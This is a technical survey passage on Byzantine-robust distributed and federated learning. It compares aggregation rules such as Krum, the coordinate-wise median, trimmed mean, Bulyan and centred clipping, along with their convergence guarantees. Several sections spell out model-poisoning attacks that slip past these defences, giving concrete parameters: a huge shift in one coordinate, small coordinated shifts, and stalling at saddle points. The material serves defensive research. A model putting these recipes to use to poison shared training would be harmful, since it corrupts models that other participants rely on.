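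*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studied two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the $n$ values clients sent for a parameter and takes the middle one. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. In the example, the sorted values are $-10, -10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2$. The median is 1.0. With $\beta = 2/7$, the trimmed mean is $(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/3 \approx 0.97$.

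Both results lie between the smallest and largest honest values. This holds for any attack, provided $f < n/2$ and the trimming removes at least $f$ values from each end, because a Byzantine value above all the honest ones must be among the $f$ largest. But none of the three rules returns the honest average of 1.04. The trimmed mean is lowest because the attackers sent the two smallest values, so the server cut two honest values from the top.

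Sending $-10$ is a crude attack. If both Byzantine clients send 0.9 instead, the three updates at 0.9 each score 0.01, while those at 1.0 still score 0.02, so Krum now returns 0.9. The median and the trimmed mean do not change.

With several parameters, the coordinate-wise median can be a vector that no client sent. If three clients send $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, the median is $(1,1,1)$, which is longer than any of their updates. But Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) pointed out in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* that working by coordinates helps when a faulty network corrupts a different coordinate of each client's update. The median still works as long as fewer than half of the values for any one parameter are wrong, whereas Krum returns one client's whole update, including the corrupted coordinate. They also proved that the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are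 both $(\alpha, f)$-resilient for any $f < n/2$. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the updates.

### When the gradient is smaller than the noise

These proofs of resilience have a condition attached. Let the noise in an honest gradient estimate have variance $\sigma^2$ per parameter, so that its typical length is $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's expected output lies within a distance $r = \eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ of the true gradient. Here $\eta(n,f)$ is a constant that has nothing to do with the learning rate $\eta$. If $h = n - f$ is the number of honest clients, its square is

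$$\eta(n,f)^2 = 2h + \frac{2f}{h-f-2}\,\bigl(h - 2 + f(h-1)\bigr).$$

If $\|g\| > r$, every vector within $r$ of $g$ points downhill to some extent, and Krum is $(\alpha, f)$-resilient with $\sin\alpha = r/\|g\|$. If $\|g\| < r$, some of these vectors point uphill, and the proof no longer rules them out.

For seven clients with two attackers, $\eta(7,2) = \sqrt{54} \approx 7.35$. The example's five honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the guarantee applies while the true gradient is larger than about 0.84. A gradient near 1.04 satisfies this. If the gradient later falls to 0.5 with the same noise, Krum will still return a value close to the honest ones, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the average step goes downhill.

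The condition thus tends to fail at critical points, where training is supposed to end. There, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, but those of a random batch usually do not, so noise remains even though the full gradient is zero. Blanchard and colleagues assume in their theorem that the condition holds at every $w$, which requires the noise to be zero wherever the gradient is. They acknowledge this and interpret the theorem as the weaker claim that the parameters reach a region where $\|\nabla L\| \le \eta(n,f)\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ and the loss is "almost flat". Inside that region, Byzantine clients may be able to use the noise to bias the server's choice.

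Averaging over a batch of $b$ examples divides the noise $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{b}$, so each time the gradient halves, every honest client needs a batch four times as large. Suppose the noise from a single example is ten times as long as the gradient. With $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, the batch must then exceed $54 \times 100 = 5{,}400$ examples. With $n = 100$ and $f = 10$, it must exceed about 43,000. The coordinate-wise median needs smaller batches, because the constant in Xie and colleagues' proof is only $\sqrt{n-f}$, or 2.24 for the seven clients.

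An operator can check the condition by measuring the noise. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) does so for the first 100 steps of training, with several batch sizes, and compares the result with the limits for two aggregation rules, which become stricter as $f$ grows. The test would be harder to pass later in training if the gradient shrinks, as Tran and colleagues found it did for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

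### How much accuracy does a fixed amount of data allow?

Blanchard and colleagues assume that clients can draw fresh examples forever. Yin and colleagues considered a more realistic case, in which each of the $n$ clients holds a fixed set of $s$ examples from the same distribution. They measured the error as the distance from the parameters $w^*$ that are best for the whole distribution, not just for the training data. If the loss is strongly convex, then after enough rounds

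$$\|w_T - w^*\| = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}\right) \text{ for the trimmed mean,}$$

and the median has the same bound plus $1/s$. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides logarithms and factors that do not depend on $f$, $n$ or $s$.

The term $1/\sqrt{ns}$ is the ordinary statistical error from having only $ns$ examples, which exists even without an attack. The other term comes from the attackers. A client's own estimate is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{s}$, which lets a Byzantine client lie by about that much, and the effect on the result is proportional to the Byzantine share $f/n$. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on these two terms by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

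With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and ten attackers, the statistical term and the attackers' term both equal 0.001, so the attack roughly doubles the bound. In general, the attackers' term is the larger one when $f$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$. Adding honest clients reduces the statistical term towards zero, but the attackers' term stays the same if the Byzantine share stays at 10%. The median's bound has an extra $1/s$ term because the median of skewed gradients differs from their mean. This term matters when there are more clients than examples per client, as is usual with phones.

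The dependence on the number of parameters limits what these results offer for neural networks. For the median, the theorem requires

$$\frac{f}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(\cdot)}{n-f}} + \frac{0.4748\,S}{\sqrt{s}} \ <\ \frac12 ,$$

where $S$ bounds the skewness of the gradients and the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. The square root alone has to be below one half, so there must be more than $4d\log(\cdot)$ honest clients. A small network with 100,000 parameters would need over 400,000 of them. The trimmed mean's theorem has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to $d$, it needs gradients with few extreme values, and the server has to know an upper limit on $f$. When the loss is not convex, the bounds apply to the smallest gradient over all rounds instead of to the distance from $w^*$.

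In practice the rules can work well outside these conditions. Yin and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with 40 clients, two of which had replaced every digit label $y$ with $9 - y$. The attack reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median still reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. These attackers only poisoned their data, so the test was much easier than the worst case in the theorems.

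### A bound on the final gradient

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, objected to the assumption that noise vanishes with the gradient, which they said is often false in practice. Their own definition applies to the whole training algorithm instead of a single step. An algorithm is $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilient if, despite up to $f$ Byzantine clients, it outputs a model $\hat w$ with

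$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\hat w)\|^2 \le \varepsilon .$$

Farhadkhani and colleagues reach this with clients that send momentum, a running average of their past gradients, so that the noise in the honest updates averages out. The noise in a single gradient needs only a finite variance $v^2$ (which is $d\sigma^2$ in the notation used for Krum). They measure an aggregation rule by a coefficient $\lambda$, which limits how far its output can lie from the honest average as a multiple of the largest distance between two honest updates. After $T$ rounds,

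$$\varepsilon = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n-f} + \lambda^2 (n-f)\right)}\right).$$

The bound goes to zero as training continues, for any $f < n/2$, though halving it takes four times as many rounds. It applies to the trimmed mean, both kinds of median and a variant of Krum. If attackers are very rare, adding honest clients improves the bound for the trimmed mean but worsens it for the medians and the Krum variant, which do not average and so do not benefit from more estimates.

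A small $\varepsilon$ guarantees a small gradient, but not a low loss. On the one-parameter curve with two valleys, the point $w = 0.001$ beside the hilltop passes a test with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, because its squared slope is only about 0.0006. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm could in theory get stuck at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The output $\hat w$ is also chosen at random from the models of all $T$ rounds. An operator would normally deploy the last model, for which the theorem gives no separate guarantee.

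### Staying close to the honest average

A good aggregation rule must do more than limit the influence of attackers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) showed this in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* with examples that contain no attackers. If an odd number of clients each send $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the true mean is 0, but Krum and the median must return $+1$ or $-1$, however many clients there are. In another test, they divided MNIST images among 16 honest clients after making each digit class half as common as the one before. Each client computed its gradient from a single image, and most of those images belonged to the two most common classes. The median-based rules learned only these two classes and stopped at 75% accuracy.

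Karimireddy and colleagues therefore require the error to disappear along with the attackers. Let $\delta$ be the Byzantine share of the clients, let $\bar x$ be the average of the honest updates, and suppose that the honest updates are independent with $\mathbb{E}\|x_i - x_j\|^2 \le \rho^2$. A rule is $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F - \bar x\|^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2 \qquad \text{for every } \delta \le \delta_{\max} .$$

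The rule must return the exact average when there are no attackers, and also when all honest updates agree, since the majority is then easy to recognise. Otherwise it may make an error, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that some error of order $\delta\rho^2$ is unavoidable.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that centred clipping meets this definition. The rule starts from a guess, such as the previous round's result, shortens any update that lies too far from the guess, and then averages the updates. The proof gives $\delta_{\max} = 0.1$ and $c = 4000$. With 10% Byzantine clients, the squared error could be as large as $400\rho^2$, which puts the output up to $20\rho$ from the honest average, where $\rho$ is the limit on the typical distance between honest updates. They did not try to find the best constants, and the theorem is more useful for how the error scales than for its size. Karimireddy,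 He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use a stricter version in which the rule must work without knowing $\rho$. If the server first averages the updates in small random groups, Krum can meet this version when less than a quarter of clients are Byzantine, and the two medians can when less than half are.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, removed probability from the definition. A rule is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n - f$ of them with average $\bar x_S$,

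$$\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar x_S\|^2 \ \le\ \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{i \in S} \|x_i - \bar x_S\|^2 .$$

The sum on the right, divided by $n-f$, is the variance of the updates in $S$. Since the server doesn't know which clients are honest, the inequality has to hold for every set $S$ that might be the honest one. In the seven-client example, the variance of the honest updates is 0.0104. Krum's squared error is 0.15 times this variance when the attackers send $-10$, and 1.9 times when they send 0.9. The plain average's squared error is about 960 times the variance under the first attack, and an attacker can make it arbitrarily large.

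No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose five of the seven clients send 0 and two send 1. The five that sent 0 might be the honest clients. Their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest clients might also be the two that sent 1 and three of those that sent 0, with an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The squared error is then 0.16, which is two thirds of the variance, equal to $f/(n-2f)$.

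As the number of attackers falls, this lower limit and the trimmed mean's coefficient both shrink toward zero, but Krum's coefficient does not. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defined the best possible coefficient of each rule, $\kappa^*$, as the largest ratio of squared error to variance that any input can produce. Earlier papers had calculated only upper limits on $\kappa^*$, and Bareilles and colleagues found that some limits thought to be tight were loose. With 100 clients and ten attackers, their formulas put Krum's $\kappa^*$ between 1.2 and 6.6, while the lower limit for any rule is 0.125.

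Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, is robust in this sense. Practitioners usually prefer Multi-Krum to Krum. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof of $(\alpha, f)$-resilience for a slower version that reruns Krum after each selection, but left the simpler version unproven. For the same 100 clients, with $m = 90$, Multi-Krum's $\kappa^*$ is between 0.5 and 2.6. In the seven-client example with values of $-10$, Multi-Krum with $m = 5$ selects the five honest updates and returns their average, 1.04.

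Allouah and colleagues turn $\kappa$ into a convergence guarantee. Let $L_H$ be the average loss of the honest clients, and let $G^2$ now stand for a limit on the variance of their gradients, which differ because their data do. If clients send exact gradients and the server outputs the model from the round with the smallest aggregate, then

$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat w)\|^2 \ \le\ 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4C\,(L_H(w_0) - L_H^*)}{T} .$$

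The second term vanishes with more training, but the first stays unless the honest clients' gradients agree everywhere. The guarantee also applies to $L_H$, which differs from the loss the federation set out to minimise because it excludes a Byzantine client's data, even if the client is merely faulty and its data are useful.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, found that $(f, \kappa)$-robustness turns the problem into ordinary gradient descent with slightly wrong gradients, for which optimisation theory already had results. If the honest loss is strongly convex, with curvature at least $\mu$, it ends within about $\kappa G^2/\mu$ of its minimum. The argument does not depend on who the attackers are or what they want. Robustness limits the size of the error they can cause in each round, but not its direction.

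Researchers are still adjusting the definition. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) removes the squares from both sides and shows that the geometric and coordinate-wise medians satisfy the new version.

### What the server has to get right in every round

In nearly all of these theorems, clients send gradients or running averages of gradients. The results don't directly apply to FedAvg, where clients take many local steps before reporting. Yin and colleagues analyse one extreme case, where each client fully minimises its own loss and the server takes the median of the resulting models, but they could prove a guarantee only for quadratic losses.

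The theorems' limits on the number of attackers also apply to the clients that report in a given round, not to the whole population. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) examines the consequences when clients come and go. Suppose 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws ten clients at random each round. Krum allows at most three attackers among the ten, but about 12% of rounds will have more. In about 3% of rounds, at least half of the clients will be Byzantine, which is too many for any of the rules. Such a round may not ruin the model, since the damage depends on what the attackers send, but over hundreds of rounds the theorem's conditions will almost certainly fail several times.

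| Guarantee | Assumptions about honest clients | Byzantine clients tolerated | Sense in which training converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(\alpha, f)$-resilience with Krum | Same data distribution; noise small compared with the gradient | $f < (n-2)/2$ | The gradient goes to zero if the noise vanishes with it; otherwise training reaches a nearly flat region |
| $(\alpha, f)$-resilience with either median | As for Krum, with other constants | $f < n/2$ | As for Krum |
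| Statistical rate with the coordinate-wise median | Same distribution; fixed data; limited skewness; several clients per parameter | Somewhat below $n/2$ | Close to the best parameters if the loss is strongly convex; otherwise a small gradient in some round |
| Statistical rate with the trimmed mean | Same distribution; fixed data; few extreme gradients | $f < n/2$, with a known upper limit | As for the coordinate-wise median |
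| $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilience with momentum | Same distribution; noise of finite variance | $f < n/2$ | The expected squared gradient at a random round goes to zero |
| $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-robustness with centred clipping and momentum | Same distribution; noise of finite variance | $f \le n/10$ | The expected squared gradient, averaged over all rounds, goes to zero |
| $(f, \kappa)$-robustness | Exact gradients that differ by a limited amount | $f < n/2$ | The squared gradient of the honest loss falls to at most $4\kappa G^2$ in some round |

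## How can training converge to a useless model?

A convergence guarantee usually ensures that the gradient goes to zero, but not which critical point training reaches. El Mhamdi and colleagues argued in 2018 that "convergence is not enough", because Byzantine clients can steer training to a critical point where the model hardly works. They built an attack that defeats Krum and similar aggregation rules, and proposed a new rule, Bulyan, that gives attackers much less influence over the resulting model.

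### A large error in a single parameter

Krum and related rules reject updates that lie far from the others. In a large model, however, honest updates also lie far from one another, because their small differences add up over all the parameters. If two honest updates typically differ by $\delta$ in each of $d$ parameters, the Euclidean distance between them is

$$\sqrt{\delta^2 + \dots + \delta^2} = \delta\sqrt{d} .$$

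With $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the distance is 10. A vector that matches an honest update in every parameter but one, where it is off by 10, lies at the same distance. That error is a thousand times the usual difference, but a rule that uses only distances cannot distinguish the two cases. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) compares this to the diagonal of a cube. A square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of $\sqrt2$, a cube has one of $\sqrt3$, and a $d$-dimensional cube has one of $\sqrt d$.

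The attacker waits for the honest updates, averages them and adds a number $\gamma$ to one coordinate of the average. It looks for the largest $\gamma$ that the aggregation rule will still accept, and all $f$ Byzantine clients send the result. The average is a good starting point because it is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to each other. In the example, it is about $10/\sqrt2 \approx 7.1$ from each honest update.

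Against Krum, it also helps the attackers to send identical copies. Suppose 27 of 57 clients are Byzantine. Krum then scores each update by its squared distances to its 28 nearest neighbours. A Byzantine update has 26 copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score, each with a squared distance of $\gamma^2 + 50$. An honest update has 28 honest neighbours, each at a squared distance of 100. Krum therefore picks the Byzantine update as long as

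$$2(\gamma^2 + 50) < 28 \times 100, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma < 36.7 ,$$

which is 3,670 times the usual difference. In general, when $n = 2f + 3$, the limit is $\delta\sqrt{fd/2}$. Fewer attackers have less room, but still plenty: for 9 among 39 clients the same calculation gives 9.5.

El Mhamdi and colleagues found that two other rules also leave the attacker room of order $\sqrt d$. The medoid rule returns the update with the smallest sum of distances to the others, and the room it leaves grows with $f$ instead of $\sqrt f$. The rule they call Brute averages the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together. A server could instead measure distance by the largest difference in any one parameter, which would expose a single huge coordinate. The attacker can then add $\gamma$ to every coordinate, because this measure doesn't add up the differences.

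*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019), a later paper by the same researchers, estimates how much computation the attack takes. Finding the best vector to a precision $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $nd/\epsilon$ operations. For 100 clients, a billion parameters and a precision of $10^{-9}$, that is $10^{20}$ operations per round. The paper concludes that a rule like Krum may be good enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. But an attacker hardly needs that much precision. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the same formula gives $10^{13}$ operations, which one graphics card can do in seconds.

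### Why the attack does not contradict the proofs

The poisoned update can satisfy both conditions of $(\alpha, f)$-resilience because they only loosely restrict movement perpendicular to the gradient. If the true gradient is zero in the attacked coordinate, adding $\gamma$ there moves the update perpendicular to the gradient. Against Krum, the largest possible $\gamma$ is about $\sqrt f$ times the length of the noise in one honest update, and the unspecified constants in the second condition can be large enough to allow this.

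Such a movement can determine where training ends. Suppose that one of the model's million parameters contributes to the loss through the curve with two valleys, and is at $w = 0.5$. The slope there is $-13.5$, so honest training moves $w$ right, towards the deep valley at $w = 2$. If the attackers make this coordinate of the aggregate 100, a learning rate of 0.01 takes $w$ to $-0.5$, on the other side of the hill. The full step can still point downhill because of the other parameters. The attackers can now stop, because honest gradients will take $w$ to the shallow valley at $-1$ and keep it there. The gradient goes to zero, so the theorem still holds. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such a push can also help, since a clumsy Byzantine client may accidentally move a model out of a bad valley.

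This explains how a rule can converge as proved and still produce a bad model. It is less clear that this happened in El Mhamdi and colleagues' experiments, because they measured test accuracy and not the gradient. Krum's proof also requires the gradient to be more than about 209 times as large as the noise when 27 of 57 clients are attackers. Even if the noise from a single image were no larger than the gradient, each client would need batches of about 44,000 images to meet that requirement. The clients in the experiment used batches of 83, so Krum's guarantee probably never applied.

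### What happened in the experiments

El Mhamdi and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST and one with about a million on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate and the number of attackers:

| Task | Initial learning rate | Attackers | Krum | Medoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 27 of 57, first 50 rounds only | No recovery in the next 950 rounds | No recovery in the next 950 rounds |
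| MNIST | 1 | 9 of 39 | Failed | Failed |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 9 of 39 | Learned, but slowly | Learned, but slowly |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 18 of 39 | Accuracy fell by 33% | Failed |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 18 of 39 | Failed | Failed |

The first row is the most striking because every client was honest for the last 950 rounds. An operator who removed the attackers at round 50 would still have had to restart from an earlier copy of the model.

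The learning rate multiplies the attacker's $\gamma$. At a rate of 0.2, the poisoned parameter moves a fifth as far in each round as at a rate of 1, and honest training seems able to withstand that. The attack therefore depends partly on a setting that the server controls, though lowering the rate also slows training.

Brute kept its accuracy on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1, but it too failed on CIFAR-10 when the rate was 0.5. It also faced an easier test. Its search is so slow that El Mhamdi and colleagues could run it with only 11 clients, five of them Byzantine, and they gave each client batches of 256 images, which reduces the noise that can hide an attack. On MNIST, their formulas imply that attackers had about a ninth as much room to deviate against Brute as against Krum.

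El Mhamdi and colleagues also write that a single Byzantine client can make any of the known rules learn a useless model. The $\sqrt d$ argument applies to a single client, but their experiments always used at least five, and at least nine against Krum and the medoid, so they did not test how much damage one client would do in practice.

### How Bulyan limits each parameter

Bulyan combines a distance-based rule such as Krum with a check on every parameter:

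1. Run Krum on all the updates, move the update it picks into a selection, and run Krum again on the rest. Repeat until the selection contains $\theta = n - 2f$ updates.
2. For each parameter separately, find the median of the $\theta$ selected values, and average the $\beta = \theta - 2f$ values closest to it.

An update with one huge coordinate can survive the first stage. In the second stage, the server drops the $2f$ values farthest from the median, and at least $f$ of these come from honest clients. A Byzantine value therefore stays only if it is no farther from the median than some honest value. The median lies between honest values because most of the selected updates are honest.

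This argument requires $n \ge 4f + 3$, so just under a quarter of the clients can be Byzantine. With 57 clients, Bulyan can handle 13 attackers, whereas Krum's theorem allows 27. In the 2018 version, the last run of Krum has only $2f+1$ updates to choose from, two fewer than Krum requires. The 2019 paper fixes this by stopping the selection at $n - 2f - 2$ updates.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in each parameter, Bulyan's output differs from any honest client's value by an expected $O(\sigma/\sqrt d)$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the length of the whole noise vector. In the example, $\sigma$ is about 7.1 and $\sigma/\sqrt d$ about 0.007, so the distance attackers can move a single parameter shrinks from 36.7 to roughly the ordinary difference between clients. The division by $\sqrt d$ assumes the noise is spread evenly over the parameters. If a few parameters account for most of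 the noise, attackers can move those parameters further.

Bulyan allows at most 9 attackers among 39 clients. In tests with that many, it matched the accuracy of a plain average of the honest updates. This held on MNIST at both learning rates and on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.25, where the attack did harm Krum and the medoid.

Bulyan also has drawbacks when nobody attacks. With 39 clients and $f = 9$, each parameter of the output is an average of only three values, so it is noisier than an average of 39. El Mhamdi and colleagues compared the accuracy of Bulyan and plain averaging partway through training without attackers, and found that the gap became small once each client used batches of about 24 images on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10. Bulyan also requires more computation on the server. Damaskinos and colleagues measured an overhead of 43% for Bulyan and 19% for Multi-Krum, compared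 with standard TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

Bulyan limits how far attackers can move each parameter, but they can still shift all the parameters at once, each by an ordinary amount. Baruch and colleagues later defeated Bulyan this way.

Other rules avoid the $\sqrt d$ factor without Bulyan's voting. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter that finds the direction in which the updates vary most, discards outliers along it, and repeats. Updates that share one huge coordinate create such a direction. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the honest updates in their most variable direction. The medians and the trimmed mean can be off by up to about $\sqrt d\,s$, while the filter's error is at most a constant or nearly constant multiple of $s$. Earlier filters of this kind needed time proportional to at least $nd^2$, which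 is too slow for a large network. Lee and colleagues reduced this to nearly $nd$, but their proof requires that fewer than one client in twelve be Byzantine.

Some influence of $d$ remains after filtering, because $s$ can grow with $d$. For example, 101 honest updates can vary in at most 100 independent directions, however many parameters there are. So with a million parameters and $\delta = 0.01$, $s$ must be at least 0.7, even though the standard deviation in any single parameter is only 0.007.

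### Weak and strong resilience

The 2019 paper by El-Mhamdi and colleagues turned the difference between Krum and Bulyan into two definitions. A rule is weakly resilient if training converges to some point with zero gradient despite $f$ Byzantine clients. It is strongly resilient if, in addition, each coordinate $i$ of its output $F$ stays close to that of some honest update $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|F_i - V_i| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

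Damaskinos and colleagues say strong resilience is meant to bring training to a state it "could have" reached without Byzantine clients. That goal concerns the final model, but the definition limits only the output of each round, and neither paper proves that this limit guarantees a good final model.

The curve with two valleys shows why such a proof would be difficult. At $w = 0.001$, just right of the hilltop, the slope is $-0.024$. Attackers who can add only 0.05 to the aggregate will reverse its direction and send the model to the shallow valley. Honest noise of the same size could do this too, so training could have ended there without an attack. But honest noise is equally likely to push either way, while attackers can push the same way in every round.

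### Can a guarantee about gradients exclude bad critical points?

Hilltops and saddle points are easier to exclude than other critical points because the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, so a small push can get training moving again. This downward curve corresponds to a negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Under a second-order guarantee, training reaches a point where the gradient is small and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is far below zero.

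Attackers can stop training near a local maximum of the loss. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes an aggregation rule whose output is always within $\Delta$ of the true gradient. One of its examples is the loss $(w^2-1)^2/4$, which has a local maximum at 0 and minima at $\pm1$. Between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, the slope is smaller than $\Delta$, so the attackers can make the aggregate zero and stop training there. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the loss stays at about 0.25 instead of falling to 0. On the convex loss $(w-1)^2$, the same attackers can stop training only where the loss is at most 0.0025.

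When the aggregate is small, their algorithm, ByzantinePGD, moves the model a short random distance and lets it descend again. If the model then travels far, it was not in a valley, so training continues. If it stays nearby after several attempts, the server accepts it. They prove that the final gradient is at most $4\Delta$ and that the lowest eigenvalue is at least about $-\Delta^{2/5}$, ignoring other factors. They also prove that no algorithm with only such inexact gradients can guarantee a gradient below $\Delta/2$ or a lowest eigenvalue above $-\sqrt\Delta/2$.

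Those other factors include $d^{1/5}$ and a large constant, which they did not try to optimise. For a million parameters, the eigenvalue bound is uninformative unless $\Delta$ is below about $10^{-15}$. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) gave a stronger guarantee for an algorithm that permanently removes clients whose gradients, summed over many rounds, differ too much from the rest. If fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, the algorithm reaches points with a gradient of at most $\varepsilon$ and no eigenvalue below $-\sqrt\varepsilon$, though the number of rounds grows in proportion to $d$.

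A second-order guarantee excludes the hilltop at $w = 0$ on the two-valley curve, where the second derivative is $-24$, but not the shallow valley at $w = -1$, where the second derivative is 36 and the loss is 27. Excluding that valley requires an assumption about the shape of the loss. Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing*, note that in several problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, every point that passes the second-order test is a global minimum. Their algorithm reaches such points despite corrupted data, with an error that doesn't grow with the number of parameters, $d$. However, it has to estimate the Hessian as well as the gradient, and it needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, or roughly a trillion for a network with a million parameters.

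A common alternative is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires

$$\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 \ \ge\ 2\mu\,(L(w) - L^*) \qquad \text{for every } w \text{ and some } \mu > 0 .$$

Under this condition, a small gradient implies a loss near the minimum $L^*$. The two-valley curve violates it at $w = -1$, where the left side is zero and the right side is $54\mu$. The condition thus assumes that bad critical points do not exist, which nobody can check for a large network. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) proves convergence with and without the condition, but without it the theorem bounds only the average squared gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) likewise bounds the size of the gradient, for a robust version of the optimiser Muon. An extra assumption about the smoothness of the loss improves its bound, but not the part of the error that Byzantine clients cause.

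Even a model with the lowest possible training loss can do poorly on new examples. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) reports starting points from which ordinary SGD reaches such a model. Constructing these starting points requires only unlabelled training data. An attacker who controls the parameters for the first 50 rounds, as in the MNIST experiment, in effect chooses the starting point for all the honest training that follows. A server could detect a useless model by measuring its accuracy on clean test data, but Ruan and colleagues point out that servers often have no such data.

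## How do small, repeated changes stop training from improving?

Krum and Bulyan exclude updates, or single values, that lie unusually far from the rest. Baruch and colleagues evaded both with updates that were no further from the rest than many honest ones. Their attack shifts every parameter slightly in the same direction, round after round, and the shifts add up. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes a related attack that reverses the server's step once the gradient is small. Both attacks are hard to detect because honest updates are noisy, so the main defence is to have each client average its own gradients over time, which reduces the noise.

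### Hiding within the honest spread

Let $\bar V_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' values for parameter $j$. Every Byzantine client sends

$$\bar V_j + z\,\sigma_j \qquad \text{for every } j .$$

The attackers want a large $z$ that still leaves a few honest clients further out than they are. If the attackers and those honest clients together form a majority, the median is the attackers' value.

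In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 clients are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients whose values lie farther from the mean than their own. Baruch and colleagues treat the values as normally distributed and set $z$ to 1.75, which exceeds a share $(50-2)/50 = 0.96$ of them.

A shift of 1.75 standard deviations is slightly too large, because only the 26 honest clients can lie beyond the attackers. Each has a 4% chance of exceeding $\bar V_j + 1.75\sigma_j$, so two or more exceed it for only about 28% of parameters. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) count only the honest clients. This changes the share to $24/26$ and $z$ to about 1.43, so two or more honest clients lie beyond the attackers for about 60% of parameters. The attack does not depend on the attackers' value being the exact median, though.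 If too few honest values lie beyond the attackers, the median is still close to the highest honest values.

The same vector gets past Krum. Suppose the noise is independent and has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ parameters. The squared distance is then about $2d\sigma^2$ between two honest updates and about $(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2$ between an honest update and the attackers' vector. These are equal for $z = 1$. With ten attackers among 51 clients, Krum scores each update by adding up its 39 smallest squared distances. An honest update scores about $39 \times 2d\sigma^2 = 78\,d\sigma^2$. The attackers' vector has nine identical copies at distance zero, so it scores only about $30 \times 2d\sigma^2 = 60\,d\sigma^2$, and Krum selects it because its score is lower.

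### Why plain averaging did best

Baruch and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, about 20% of them Byzantine, and $z = 1$. Without an attack it reached 59.6% accuracy. The falls they report must be relative to that figure, since accuracy could not drop by 66 points. The last column below is a calculation for normally distributed honest values, not a measurement:

| Aggregation rule | Reported fall in accuracy | Accuracy left | Shift of the aggregate in each parameter |
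|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% | $1\sigma$ |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% | up to $0.8\sigma$ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% | $0.5\sigma$ |
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% | $0.2\sigma$ |

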